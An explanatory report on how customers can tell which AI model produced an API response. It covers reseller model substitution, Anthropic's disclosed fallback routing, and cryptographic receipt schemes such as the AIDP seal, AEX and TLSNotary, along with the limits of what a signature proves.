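# Signing and proving which AI model produced a response, compared with testing its behaviour

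## Why can a customer not tell which model answered?

Most people and companies that use a large language model send text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and sends text back. The provider keeps the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) on its servers. Programs send and receive this text through an application programming interface, or API. The provider may have developed the model, as Anthropic did with Claude, or it may serve a model that another company released for download. In both cases, the customer chooses a model by name and pays the price listed for it, but cannot see the computers that produce the response.

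A response's serving identity is the model and configuration that produced it. An ordinary API reply comes with neither of the two kinds of evidence about it. The first is attestation, the umbrella term for cryptographic evidence that a provider attaches to a response, from a plain signature to a mathematical proof of the computation. The second is a behavioural test, in which the customer infers the model from its outputs.

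### One request, followed to the server

Suppose a customer's program asks for GPT-5 through an intermediary (a reseller, router or gateway between the customer and the provider). The program sends a message with one field for the model's name and another for the prompt. The intermediary reads the message, may change it, adds its own account key and forwards it to the provider. There, a load balancer picks one of many machines, which loaded a model's weights long before the request arrived. That machine generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Other software puts the answer in a reply that also has a field for the model's name, and the reply returns through the intermediary.

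A program writes the model's name into the reply, and nothing along this route computes it from the weights. In a well-run system the name is right because that program knows where it sent the request. In an example from *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a developer guide by Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), a request asks for one Claude model, a different one answers, and the reply names the one that answered. An intermediary could overwrite the name with a line of code, and it would have to build little else, because open-source gateway software already puts many companies' models behind one common format and handles routing, retries and resale. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 17 resellers they identified ran on such software, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI.

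Encryption does little to help a customer identify the model, because a secure web connection only confirms who operates the server the customer connects to. If the customer goes through an intermediary, that server is the intermediary's. Asking the model is also unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models' answers about their identity were then a poor guide to which models they were.

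### How a name and a model come apart

Model substitution means serving a model or configuration other than the one claimed. Cai and colleagues define it formally. Let $P_{spec}(y|x)$ be the probability that the advertised model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and let $P_{actual}(y|x)$ be the same probability at the endpoint, the network address that the customer calls. The provider is serving faithfully if the two are equal for every prompt that customers send, and a substitution has occurred if they differ for some prompt. This definition does not depend on motive. Fraud and a bug can produce the same difference, so the causes are worth separating.

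The first cause is deliberate swapping. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B while running the 70B version keeps the difference. Cai and colleagues also describe a milder variant, in which a provider reroutes requests from an overloaded model to a less busy one. A provider trying to avoid detection would swap only some requests, or recognise well-known test questions and send those to the advertised model.

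A provider can also serve a degraded version of a model under the right name. Quantisation, for example, means storing or computing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and money but slightly changes the outputs. Whether a quantised model still counts as the same model depends on what the provider promised, and many price lists are vague about this. Misconfiguration can do as much damage. Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and many vendors serve it from the same public weights. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* calls the difference between third-party APIs and the company's own "widespread", and traces a significant share of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Moonshot sells the official API, so it has an interest in that comparison.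 But problems also occur where nobody had a motive to cheat. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of debugging K2's tool calls (structured requests from the model to other software) on vLLM, a widely used serving engine. The engineer wanted to match Moonshot's endpoint, which had executed thousands of tool calls without one format error.

Providers also change the service behind a model name without announcing it. In 2026 many users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after what Fortune (2026) described as quietly rolled-out changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline in quality to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, all resolved by 20 April, and stated that the API was not affected. By that account, two customers could use the same model in the same week and get noticeably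 different service, because the configuration around the model had changed for only one of them.

The last cause is a fault, in which case the provider's own records may be wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such cases from 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and because routing was "sticky", a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. Two other bugs corrupted token selection, so Thai characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and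 nothing in the episode contradicts that. But its own evaluations had missed the problem, so for some weeks it could not have told a customer which replies came from a correctly configured model.

### When the provider announces the switch

A provider can also switch models openly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen each request. If they flagged a request as involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to train a rival model on Claude's outputs, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 was to answer instead. At launch, Anthropic put the share of sessions affected at less than 5% and promised to tell users each time a switch happened.

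According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the apps switch models automatically and notify the user, while the API blocks the request and returns a reason unless the developer has opted in to fallback. With fallback on, the reply names Opus 4.8 and normally marks where the switch took place. The marker is missing when an earlier turn had already moved the conversation to Opus, so Bricken and colleagues tell developers to rely on the usage record at the end of the reply, which lists every model that ran. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that even professional testers could not readily tell whether a Mythos-class model (the tier Fable 5 belongs to) or a lesser one had answered them.

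Anthropic's original system card described a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness" on requests to Claude about building frontier language models, without notifying the user (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described this as a silent downgrade to a less capable model. That may not be quite right, since the changelog Anthropic added on 11 June lists fallback to an Opus model as the new behaviour, which suggests that the first version worked differently. Customers learned of the policy from a 319-page document. Within two days Anthropic had apologised and promised to make every such intervention visible.

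The practice has continued with later models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, blocked biology and model-development requests to Fable 5.2 are rerouted to Opus 5, and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, with a label on each answer in the apps. The labels are better than no notice, but the customer has to trust Anthropic that they are accurate, and a reseller could delete them.

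### The shadow-API audit

The most direct evidence of substitution comes from resellers. Zhang and colleagues audited "shadow APIs", which they define as services that sell access to proprietary models using the seller's own credentials, do not document where they send requests, and bypass the developers' regional restrictions. This definition excludes routers such as OpenRouter, which disclose their upstream providers.

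To find these services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Ninety-two of the projects called a language-model API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for those services' addresses, collected new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. This gave them 17 services used in 187 papers, and peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

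Between September and December 2025 they tested three of the services, chosen for popularity and coverage, on eight models each, for 24 endpoints in total. Every endpoint got the same prompts and settings as the developer's official API. They checked each endpoint's identity by fingerprinting, which compares its answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints, or 45.83%, failed. Another three matched the advertised model, but their fingerprints were suspiciously far from that model's. The table lists the eleven failures, with a dash where the fingerprint matched the advertised model.

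| Advertised model | Service A matched | Service E matched | Service H matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | – | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | – |
| GPT-5-mini | – | – | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | – |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | – | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | – | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these look like straightforward fraud, with a small open model sold as GPT-5 at GPT-5's price. But in four of the eleven, the fingerprint matches a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which would not normally save money, although service A charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini-2.0-flash. A few could be errors in which fingerprinting confused closely related models. On a small testbed where the researchers knew the true models, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases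 and missed 5% of substitutions, so error alone is very unlikely to account for all eleven.

Some endpoints passed the fingerprint test but performed much worse than the official API. The widest performance gap was for Gemini-2.5-flash on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. It answered 83.82% correctly through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, a loss of up to 47.21 percentage points, although all three resellers' endpoints passed the fingerprint test. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the genuine model with its reasoning budget cut or switched off. If they are right, a customer could be served the genuine model and still get less than half as many correct answers as through the official API.

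The opposite happened with GPT-5. Two services matched GLM-4-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model, but lost only 2.22 to 7.78 points on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the claimed model on standard tasks. That is hard to believe of such a small model on such difficult problems. The figures could be explained at least as well by a false match, or by services sending different requests to different backends.

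Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports a conclusion about the backend without proving it, that a mismatch does not establish intent, and that the results for three services do not carry over to the other 14. The routes are undocumented, so a reseller whose address shows a mismatch may have been cheated by another reseller, and the audit cannot identify who is responsible.

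### Three adversaries

Since different people could be responsible, any proposed remedy has to be measured against each of them.

A dishonest intermediary controls the traffic between customer and provider. It can rewrite the prompt, send it to a cheaper model and put any model's name on the reply. It does not control the provider's servers or hold the provider's secret keys. The shadow resellers are an example, if their mismatches were deliberate.

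A dishonest provider, the adversary Cai and colleagues consider, is much stronger. It owns the machines, chooses the weights, writes the software and holds all of its own keys, so it can make a false statement in any format a customer asks for. It can also withhold information that would help a customer check which model answered, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each token.

The third adversary is an intruder in an honest provider's servers, either an outside attacker or an employee acting alone, who replaces weights or changes settings without the provider's knowledge. The damage depends on what the intruder can reach, especially whether the signing keys are on the same machines as the model. Faults like Anthropic's in 2025 involve no adversary, but they also leave the provider using, in good faith, a model name that no longer fits the service.

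### Hashes, commitments and signatures

One of the basic tools behind cryptographic remedies is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits in the common SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A few dozen characters can therefore identify hundreds of gigabytes of weights exactly, and a quantised copy of the same model will have a different hash.

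A commitment uses a hash to fix a choice in advance. To make a weight commitment, the provider takes its weights $W$ and a random string $r$ and publishes $c = H(r \,\|\, W)$, where $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean that one string follows the other. If it later reveals $r$ and $W$, anyone can repeat the calculation. The provider cannot find other weights that give the same $c$, so it cannot switch weights unnoticed. Publishing $c$ does not reveal the weights, and the random string stops outsiders from testing guesses about which model it is. However, the commitment alone does not connect the weights to any particular response, and a provider that wants to keep its weights secret cannot reveal them for others to check.

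A public-key signature ties a message to the holder of a key. The provider generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. It computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$ from the private key $sk$ and a message $m$, and anyone with the public key $pk$ can check it by running $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$. If one character of the message changes, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key.

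A message authentication code is similar to a signature but takes less computation. The sender and recipient share one secret key $k$; the sender attaches $t = \mathrm{MAC}(k, m)$ to the message $m$, and the recipient recomputes it to check that the two match. The customer can then be confident that the provider wrote the reply, since only the two of them hold the key and the customer knows that it did not write the reply itself. But the code cannot prove this to a court, or to a journal that doubts the customer's results, because the key that checks the code also creates it, so either side could have made it. Secure web connections also protect the data they carry with shared keys, so even a genuine log of a session is something the customer could have written. A signature avoids this problem because the customer holds only the public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them.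 The court or journal still has to be sure that the public key is the provider's and that nobody had stolen the private one.

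## How would a provider sign a response so that anyone can check it?

A digital signature covers an exact string of bytes, so a provider first has to decide what the string will contain. Signing the request, the response and the model's name together produces a receipt that the customer can keep and that anyone with the provider's public key can check.

Every scheme follows much the same steps. The provider collects the fields it will sign, writes them in a fixed form, hashes and signs the result, and publishes its public key. The customer rebuilds the same bytes from what it sent and received, then verifies the signature. Standard software handles the hashing and signing. The harder parts are choosing the fields, writing them unambiguously, and getting the right key to the person who checks.

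### What to put in the receipt

A provider's signature has to cover the request and the model's name as well as the text of the answer. If it covered only the answer, it would confirm that the provider once sent those words, but an intermediary could show a signed "Yes" to a customer who had asked a different question, or attach a more expensive model's name to it.

A signed timestamp lets the customer reject old receipts, but an intermediary can still replay a recent one. A nonce, which is a random value the customer generates for a single request, prevents this. The provider copies the nonce into the signed string, and the customer rejects any receipt with a different value. If the provider chose the nonce, the customer could not tell which request it belonged to.

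### Turning the fields into bytes

Most APIs send data as JSON, a text format made of named fields. Two programs can write the same JSON object with different spacing or field order, or write the number 1 as 1.0. The meaning stays the same, but the signature check fails because the bytes differ. So both sides need a canonical form, a single agreed way to write the data as bytes.

A careless canonical form can let one signature fit several different exchanges. EigenAI, which EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview* describes as a service for running open models with access on request, had this problem. It is no longer among the products on the company's home page, EigenCloud's *The open stack for open intelligence*, which in December 2026 listed three others. But its signature format, as documented in April 2026, is a useful example. The signed message joined four strings with nothing between them: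 a number for the blockchain network, the model's name, the text of all the prompt messages, and the output. The example in EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* is:

`1gpt-oss-120b-f16HelloWorldAI response here`

This string doesn't mark where one field ends and the next begins. All three rows of this table produce the same string, so a signature for one row is also valid for the other two.

| Model name | Prompt | Output |
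|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b-f16 | HelloWorld | AI response here |
| gpt-oss-120b-f16 | Hello | WorldAI response here |
| gpt-oss-120b | -f16HelloWorld | AI response here |

A dishonest customer could use this to attribute a sentence to the model that it didn't write. The customer sends a prompt that ends with "The drug is safe.", gets any answer, and later presents that sentence as the start of the model's output. The signature still verifies, and nobody can tell from it who wrote the sentence. A successful check proves only that the provider signed the joined string, although EigenCloud's documentation claims it proves that the model, prompt and output are authentic.

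The format puts the length of the whole message in front of it, following a convention from the Ethereum blockchain, but that length doesn't show where each part inside the message begins and ends. The documentation gives the length of its own example as 42, but the string has 43 characters, so anyone who copied 42 into a manual check would compute a different hash and reject a genuine signature. The format also leaves out the time, any nonce, the sampling settings and the labels that distinguish system instructions from user messages.

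The provider can easily remove the ambiguity by writing each field's length before the field, or by hashing the fields separately and signing the hashes, which all have the same length. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) uses separate hashes of the input and the output. Extra fields can also cause trouble if some programs read them and others ignore them. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) requires a checker to reject any receipt with a top-level field that the format does not define.

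### A worked example: the AIDP seal

*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 3 August 2026) proposes a full scheme for signing responses, publishing keys and checking signatures. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It has no official standing. Flores replaced it four days later with a revised version under another name, but the original is simpler and shows the basic mechanism.

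The provider first writes out a block of text. With invented values, it looks like this:

```
aidp-seal/v1
register-entry:provider.example.entry
selector:key-2026-08
model:example-model-2026-07-15
provider:Example Provider
signed-at:2026-08-03T10:15:00Z
content-length:16

AI response here
```

The order of the lines is fixed. The selector labels one of the provider's keys, so the provider can use several at once. No value above the blank line may contain a line break, because a model name containing one could add a false field to the block. The response can contain anything, because it comes last and the block already gives its length in bytes. These rules prevent EigenAI's ambiguity.

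The provider signs this block with Ed25519, a common signature algorithm that does its own hashing. In the notation used earlier, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$, where $m$ is the whole block. The provider puts the fields and the signature in a header, a line of metadata sent with the reply but outside its body. Existing programs can ignore the header and work as before.

To check the signature, the customer needs the provider's public key. Flores puts the keys in a Serving Register, a list that an organisation called a registrar maintains and signs. Each provider's entry contains its public keys, the models it may serve, the web addresses it serves them from, and whether it promises to seal every response. The customer's software must already have the registrar's public key from a source other than the register, since anyone could make a false register and include a matching key in it. The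 provider also publishes a short record under its own domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names. This record gives the identifier of the provider's register entry, the location of the register and the sealing promise.

The customer's software then makes seven checks in order:

1. It selects the register entry of the provider that the customer meant to contact, and rejects a seal that names any other entry.
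2. It confirms that the entry exists and that the registrar has not revoked it.
3. If the response has no seal, it looks up whether the provider promised to seal everything.
4. It compares the signing time with the time of receipt, and rejects a seal dated more than five minutes ahead or more than an hour earlier (both are recommended limits).
5. It finds the key that the selector names, rebuilds the block of text and verifies the signature.
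6. It confirms that the model's name is on the provider's list.
7. It confirms that the address it contacted is on the provider's list.

The order matters most at the first check. A reseller could have its own valid entry and sign every response correctly with its own key. Software that took the entry's name from the seal would then report success, even though the customer never meant to use the company that signed the response.

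If a provider registers one name for several sets of weights, it can switch between them and still pass the sixth check, so the revised draft recommends a separate name for each fixed set. Even with separate names, passing all seven checks shows only that the provider signed a claim about the model.

### When a missing seal counts as evidence

An intermediary without the provider's private key cannot forge a seal, but it can delete one. If customers treated a response with a deleted seal like one from a provider that never signs, a dishonest intermediary could delete seals without consequence.

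This is the reason for the sealing promise. A provider that declares the policy "all" promises to seal every response, so an unsealed response in its name fails the third check. If the provider declares "none" instead, it promises nothing, and the software only reports that the response has no seal.

The protection works only if the customer's software obtains the policy. An attacker who can delete a header can often block a DNS lookup too, so the software must not treat a failed lookup as "none". It uses the policy in the register instead. If the register and the DNS record differ, "all" applies. Flores also recommends that software store each provider's policy and treat a change from "all" to "none" as suspicious.

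Flores borrowed this arrangement from email, where anyone can write a false sender's name on a message. Three standards deal with the problem there:

- With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending domain signs each message using a key that it publishes under a selector. The seal works in the same way.
- The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is a published list of the computers that may send mail for a domain. The register's list of addresses is the equivalent.
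- DMARC is a published policy for what receivers should do with mail that fails those checks. The sealing promise is modelled on it.

A DKIM signature names the domain whose key should verify it. This is safe because the receiver later compares that domain with an identity it obtained separately. Flores's scheme copies DKIM but has no such later comparison, so the software has to look up the key of the provider the customer had in mind.

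### Repairs in the revised draft

Under the original scheme, the seventh check would have rejected any response bought through an intermediary, even one with a valid seal, because the customer contacts the intermediary's address, which is not on the provider's list. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) changed this. If the seal is valid but the address is not listed, the software now accepts the provider's signature, reports the response as "relayed" and shows the address it came through.

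Accepting relayed seals also helps to catch substitution. Suppose a customer asks a router for an expensive model and the router calls a cheaper one. The router can pass on the cheaper model's genuine seal, which names that model. It can delete the seal, but the customer will notice if the provider promised to seal everything. It cannot forge a seal without the provider's key. If software rejected every relayed seal, an honest router could not use one to show that it had called the model the customer asked for.

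Relaying creates another problem because the original seal did not cover the request. A router could send the provider a different prompt, perhaps with an advertiser's instructions added, and pass on the validly sealed answer. The revised seal therefore includes a hash of the request as the provider received it and a nonce of at least 128 bits from the customer. The customer's software checks the hash against its own copy of the request. If they don't match, it reports the change but does not reject the response, since many intermediaries add instructions or tools for legitimate reasons.

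The revision also corrects a mistake about stolen keys. Someone who steals the registrar's signing key can forge an entry for a provider that has a DNS record, by writing a new entry with the same identifier and their own keys. According to the original draft, this was impossible because the DNS record fixes which entry the software looks up. In the revised version, a provider can put a hash of its keys in its DNS record so that a forged entry won't match, but providers that omit the hash are still exposed.

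Another problem with the original version was that retiring a key invalidated every seal made with it, so routine maintenance could void a customer's old evidence. The revised version separates retired keys, whose earlier seals remain valid, from compromised keys, whose seals all fail regardless of date, because a thief can write any date on a seal. But the rule for compromised keys also lets a provider disown an embarrassing receipt by reporting that someone stole the key. Flores acknowledges that an outsider cannot tell a real theft from a false report, and suggests as future work a public log of the register in which entries can be added but not changed or removed. The log would show when the provider reported the theft, but not whether the provider was telling the truth.

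Finally, the revision changes what the seal covers. The original seal covered the text of the model's answer, which each program had to extract from the reply. If one program included the model's reasoning or tool calls in that text and another didn't, the same signature could pass in one and fail in the other. For a response that arrives in one piece, the provider now signs the exact bytes of the reply's body after decompression. This removes the ambiguity, but the seal breaks if a gateway changes even the spacing of the JSON.

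### Receipts that survive rewriting

In March, Guan (2026) had proposed a more flexible approach. *AEX* is an extension for JSON APIs, designed for traffic that gateways rewrite on the way. It uses a published canonical form, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, so changes in spacing or field order do not invalidate the signature. The customer asks for a receipt by adding a field to the request, and the signed receipt comes back as an extra field in the reply.

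The customer also chooses how much of the request the receipt covers. The strictest mode, `full`, covers everything, so a gateway that adds even a tracking number causes a mismatch. With `top_level_exclude`, the customer lists fields that may change, such as the tracking number. With `top_level_include`, the customer lists the only fields that must stay the same. This mode also records which of the listed fields were absent, so if the customer lists the field for tools but sends none, an intermediary cannot add some undetected. However, a customer who forgets to list the model field in this mode leaves the requested model unprotected.

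The receipt contains a hash of the covered part of the request. In outline, with $H$ for SHA-256 and $J$ for the canonical JSON form,

$$q = H(t_{\text{req}} \,\|\, J(B, R_B, N)),$$

where $B$ is the chosen mode, $R_B$ is the part of the request that it covers and $N$ is the nonce, if there is one. The label $t_{\text{req}}$ is a fixed piece of text that prevents anyone from reusing a hash made for one purpose in another.

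Guan recommends including a nonce to protect privacy as well as to prevent replay. Without one, identical requests always give identical hashes, so an observer can recognise a repeated request or guess a short one by hashing likely candidates. A nonce prevents this recognition but gives only limited protection against guessing, because the provider repeats the nonce in the receipt, and an observer with the whole receipt can hash the nonce with each guess.

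Streaming needs more machinery. Most chat services send an answer in small chunks as the model generates it, and a provider cannot sign the complete text before the text exists. Signing every chunk separately would not help enough, because an intermediary could still drop chunks or change their order. AEX links the chunks in a hash chain. For the $i$-th chunk $C_i$, both sides compute

$$h_i = H(t_{\text{chunk}} \,\|\, i \,\|\, J(C_i)).$$

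The chain starts from the request and takes in one chunk at a time:

$$s_0 = H(t_{\text{stream}} \,\|\, q \,\|\, q'), \qquad s_i = H(s_{i-1} \,\|\, h_i).$$

Here $q'$ is the hash of the request that the provider finally ran, which equals $q$ if nothing changed the request. After the last of $n$ chunks, the provider signs a receipt containing $s_n$. If an intermediary swaps chunks 2 and 3, $s_2$ and every later value change. Since $s_0$ depends on the request, nobody can attach the stream to a different request. If the stream stops early, the final signature is missing.

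A provider can also sign checkpoints during the response. A checkpoint after chunk 40 contains $s_{40}$, so a customer whose connection drops at chunk 50 still has signed evidence for the first 40. Flores's revised draft has no checkpoints, only one seal before the text and one after it. The opening seal covers the provider, model and request, so software can reject a wrong model before the user reads any text. But a customer whose connection drops before the closing seal arrives has no signature on any of the text. Flores also requires software to withhold any text that arrives after the closing seal, since no signature covers it.

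An existing standard, HTTP Message Signatures, covers signing web messages in general. Flores avoided it mainly because of streaming. A signature that comes after the text would have to go in a trailer, a header sent after the body, which much client software cannot read. Both proposals instead put the closing signature inside the stream.

### Receipts from the intermediaries

AEX also lets a trusted intermediary sign for its own changes. Suppose a company's gateway adds a safety instruction to every prompt. The gateway signs a transform receipt containing the hash of the request it received, the hash of the request it sent on, and a label for the policy it applied. If a second intermediary makes another change, the first hash in its receipt must match the hash of the request the gateway sent on. The customer's software follows these receipts from $q$ to $q'$ and rejects the response if a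 receipt is missing or comes from an organisation the customer does not trust. The coverage mode and nonce stay the same throughout, so no intermediary can relax the customer's original choice.

The scheme records changes to the output similarly. The provider signs a hash of its original output, and each intermediary signs a link from the version it received to the version it passed on. For example, a gateway might remove personal data or collect a stream into a single reply. Merging two chunks also counts as a change, because it alters the chain. Guan forbids checkpoints whenever an intermediary has changed the output, because a checkpoint covers the provider's original text and a customer could mistake it for a signature on the rewritten version.

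These receipts contain hashes and labels, not the text itself, so a customer who has only the receipts can learn who changed a request but not what the new version contained. Guan also doesn't claim that an accepted change is reasonable. If a gateway the customer trusts replaces one model's name with another's, its signature identifies it as the source of the change, but the customer still has to find out what the change was.

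AEX guards against deleted signatures by letting a customer mark the receipt as required. A service that cannot supply one should then return an error. A dishonest intermediary might ignore this, but the customer's software can reject an unsigned answer to a request that required a receipt. However, the software cannot tell whether the intermediary removed a signature or the provider never signs. To distinguish these cases, the customer needs a public promise like the one in Flores's register.

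Checking the receipts takes very little time. Guan built a prototype on one computer, with a simulated provider in place of a real model, and measured 20 runs in each of five scenarios. The median verification time was about 0.5 milliseconds for a plain response and 1.5 milliseconds for a stream that an intermediary had rewritten. A test on a single machine is weak evidence of performance on real networks, but generating an answer usually takes far longer than these checks did. Compatibility is a larger gap in the evidence, because AEX depends on different programs computing identical bytes and Guan had no independent implementations to test against.

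### Using the website's certificate

Both schemes require providers to set up and publish new keys. *llm_sign*, a Python package, avoids this by using a key that every secure website already has. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, relies on certificates in which a recognised authority confirms that a public key belongs to a domain. With *llm_sign*, the provider signs each request and response with the private key of its TLS certificate and includes the certificate in the reply. The customer's software checks the certificate much as a browser would and then verifies the signature, which fails if an intermediary has altered the signed content.

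An operator of the serving engine vLLM can turn signing on with a few settings, though the integration signs only responses sent whole rather than streamed. The private key has to be available to the software that runs the model as well as to the web server, which gives an intruder another place to steal it from. Certificates also expire, so anyone checking an old receipt has to decide whether to accept an expired certificate. *llm_sign* gives providers no way to promise publicly that they sign their responses. Its more tolerant checking function accepts providers that do not sign, so a customer who uses it cannot tell such a provider from one whose signature an intermediary deleted.

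Moving the private key into protected hardware would make the key harder to steal. *AIR v1* (2026) describes receipts that a program signs inside such hardware. Darkbloom, EigenCloud's newer inference service, gives customers a hardware-held public key for checking responses.

### Evidence without the provider's help

If the provider does not sign its responses, a recording of the TLS connection cannot prove to others what the provider sent. In each new session, the server signs only the opening messages, in which the two sides agree on shared secret keys. Only those keys protect the prompt and the reply, so the customer could have forged the recording, just as they could forge a message authentication code made with a shared key.

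TLSNotary and similar protocols solve this by involving a third party, the notary, during the session. The customer and the notary act together as one client. Each has only a share of the session keys, and they communicate with the server using secure two-party computation, which lets them calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. To the server, this is an ordinary connection that requires no new software. After the reply arrives, the customer commits to its record of the session, and only then receives what it needs to reconstruct the full keys. Because the customer did not have those keys earlier, it could not have invented the server's messages.

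The notary then signs the commitment without seeing the conversation. The customer can later reveal parts of the record, such as the prompt and the reply, while hiding its account key. Anyone who trusts the notary can check those parts against the signature, but a notary that colluded with the customer could help it forge a session. The joint computation also takes much more time and data than an ordinary connection, so it is better suited to occasional audits than to every request.

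In an audit like Zhang and colleagues' study of shadow APIs, the auditor could publish notarised records of a reseller's replies, which the reseller could not plausibly dismiss as inventions. But such a record can prove only that the server at a certain address sent a reply with "GPT-5" in the model field, not that GPT-5 produced it. If the server belongs to a reseller, the record contains no evidence of where the reseller sent the prompt. If it belongs to the provider, the notary would certify the reply even if the model name were false.

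## What does a valid signature prove, and what does it leave open?

According to Flores, a valid seal proves only that someone who held a registered private key asserted that a named model produced exactly these bytes at about this time. Only the bytes are certain. The key holder is usually the provider but could be a thief, the assertion could be false, the name could refer to several sets of weights, and the time comes from the signer's own clock. Guan likewise says that an AEX receipt from a dishonest signer proves only that the signer signed it.

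Flores also warns against software that describes a valid seal in words users will read as a guarantee of which model answered. By that standard, an accurate message would be "Example Provider states that model X wrote this" rather than "Verified: written by model X".

### Intermediary, provider, intruder

A signature is most useful against a dishonest intermediary. If OpenAI had signed its responses, the resellers in the shadow-API audit could not have attached a valid OpenAI signature to another model's answer, or altered a genuine answer without invalidating its signature. An intermediary could still choose among genuine answers. For example, a shopping service could send a customer's question to the provider ten times with the same nonce and pass on the signed answer that recommends its own products. A provider could prevent this by signing only one response for each nonce.

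A dishonest provider can sign a false name. If it sells Llama-3.1-405B but runs the 70B version, it can write the larger model's name in the receipt and sign it, and the signature will still be valid. An honest provider would also issue misleading receipts if its system had a fault. During Anthropic's routing error in 2025, a receipt for a misrouted request would have correctly named Claude Sonnet 4 but not shown that the request had gone to the wrong kind of server.

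A signature's value against an intruder depends mostly on where the provider keeps the key. *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, a 2016 mailing-list post, makes this point about email. The signing key has to be on a server that handles outgoing mail, so someone who has broken in and copied the mail probably has the key too, and can sign and backdate whatever they like. The same would be true of a provider that kept its key on the machines that run the model.

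Moving the key to a separate signing service stops an intruder from copying it, but the service normally signs whatever the model's machines send. An intruder who controls those machines can submit invented text, or replace the weights and let the usual process sign the results. Without a copy of the key, the intruder can't continue the forgery once the provider shuts them out, but until then the forged receipts pass verification. Signature checks reliably detect an intruder's changes to a response only if they are made after the provider signs it, for instance in a cache or an archive.

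A stolen key also casts doubt on older receipts. Suppose a thief copies a key in August and signs a fake response dated May. Under Flores's revised rules, every seal made with that key now fails, including the one on a customer's genuine receipt from May. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a scheme for recording what AI agents do that can tell the two apart. Each receipt goes into a public, append-only log. When a signer reports a theft, the checker compares the date of the theft with the time the log accepted the receipt, and ignores the date written on the receipt. The genuine receipt has been in the log since May, and the fake one cannot have entered it before August.

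After a provider retires a signing key, people still need it to check old receipts. Someone who checks a 2026 receipt in 2031 needs the old public key and good evidence that it belonged to the provider, so somebody has to archive both.

### Is a signature from the suspect worth anything?

Song (2026) rejects signed receipts in a single sentence of *FlashProve-Next*, arguing that the signer is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Song instead proposes a cryptographic proof of the computation, and lists ways a provider might realistically save money: running a smaller model, quantising the weights, skipping layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, lowering the reasoning effort, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. A provider could do any of these and still sign every response.

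Figuera's argument about agents supports this. Courts, laboratories and notaries have long preferred records made by someone who was present but independent of the person concerned. Figuera therefore proposes that the service an agent calls should sign the record, rather than the agent or the company running the agent. This is hard to apply to a hosted model, because only the provider is present when the model runs.

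Flores accepts that no one can use a seal to detect a false model name. The argument for signing applies once someone has detected it by other means: "An unsigned false claim is deniable; a signed one is a durable, attributable artifact". Suppose a customer has kept 500 receipts from one month naming Llama-3.1-405B, and a former employee produces records showing that the provider ran the 70B version that month. Without the receipts, the provider could say that the customer had bought the responses elsewhere or made up the logs, but now it has to explain 500 false statements signed with its own key. It could still claim it made a mistake, since a receipt isn't evidence of intent, or say that someone had stolen the key.

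A receipt can help to prove that a provider was dishonest, but even a large number of valid receipts does not show that it is honest. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry in audits of agents. One authenticated action can be enough to show that an agent broke its rules, but showing that it kept them requires independent records that would have captured any violation.

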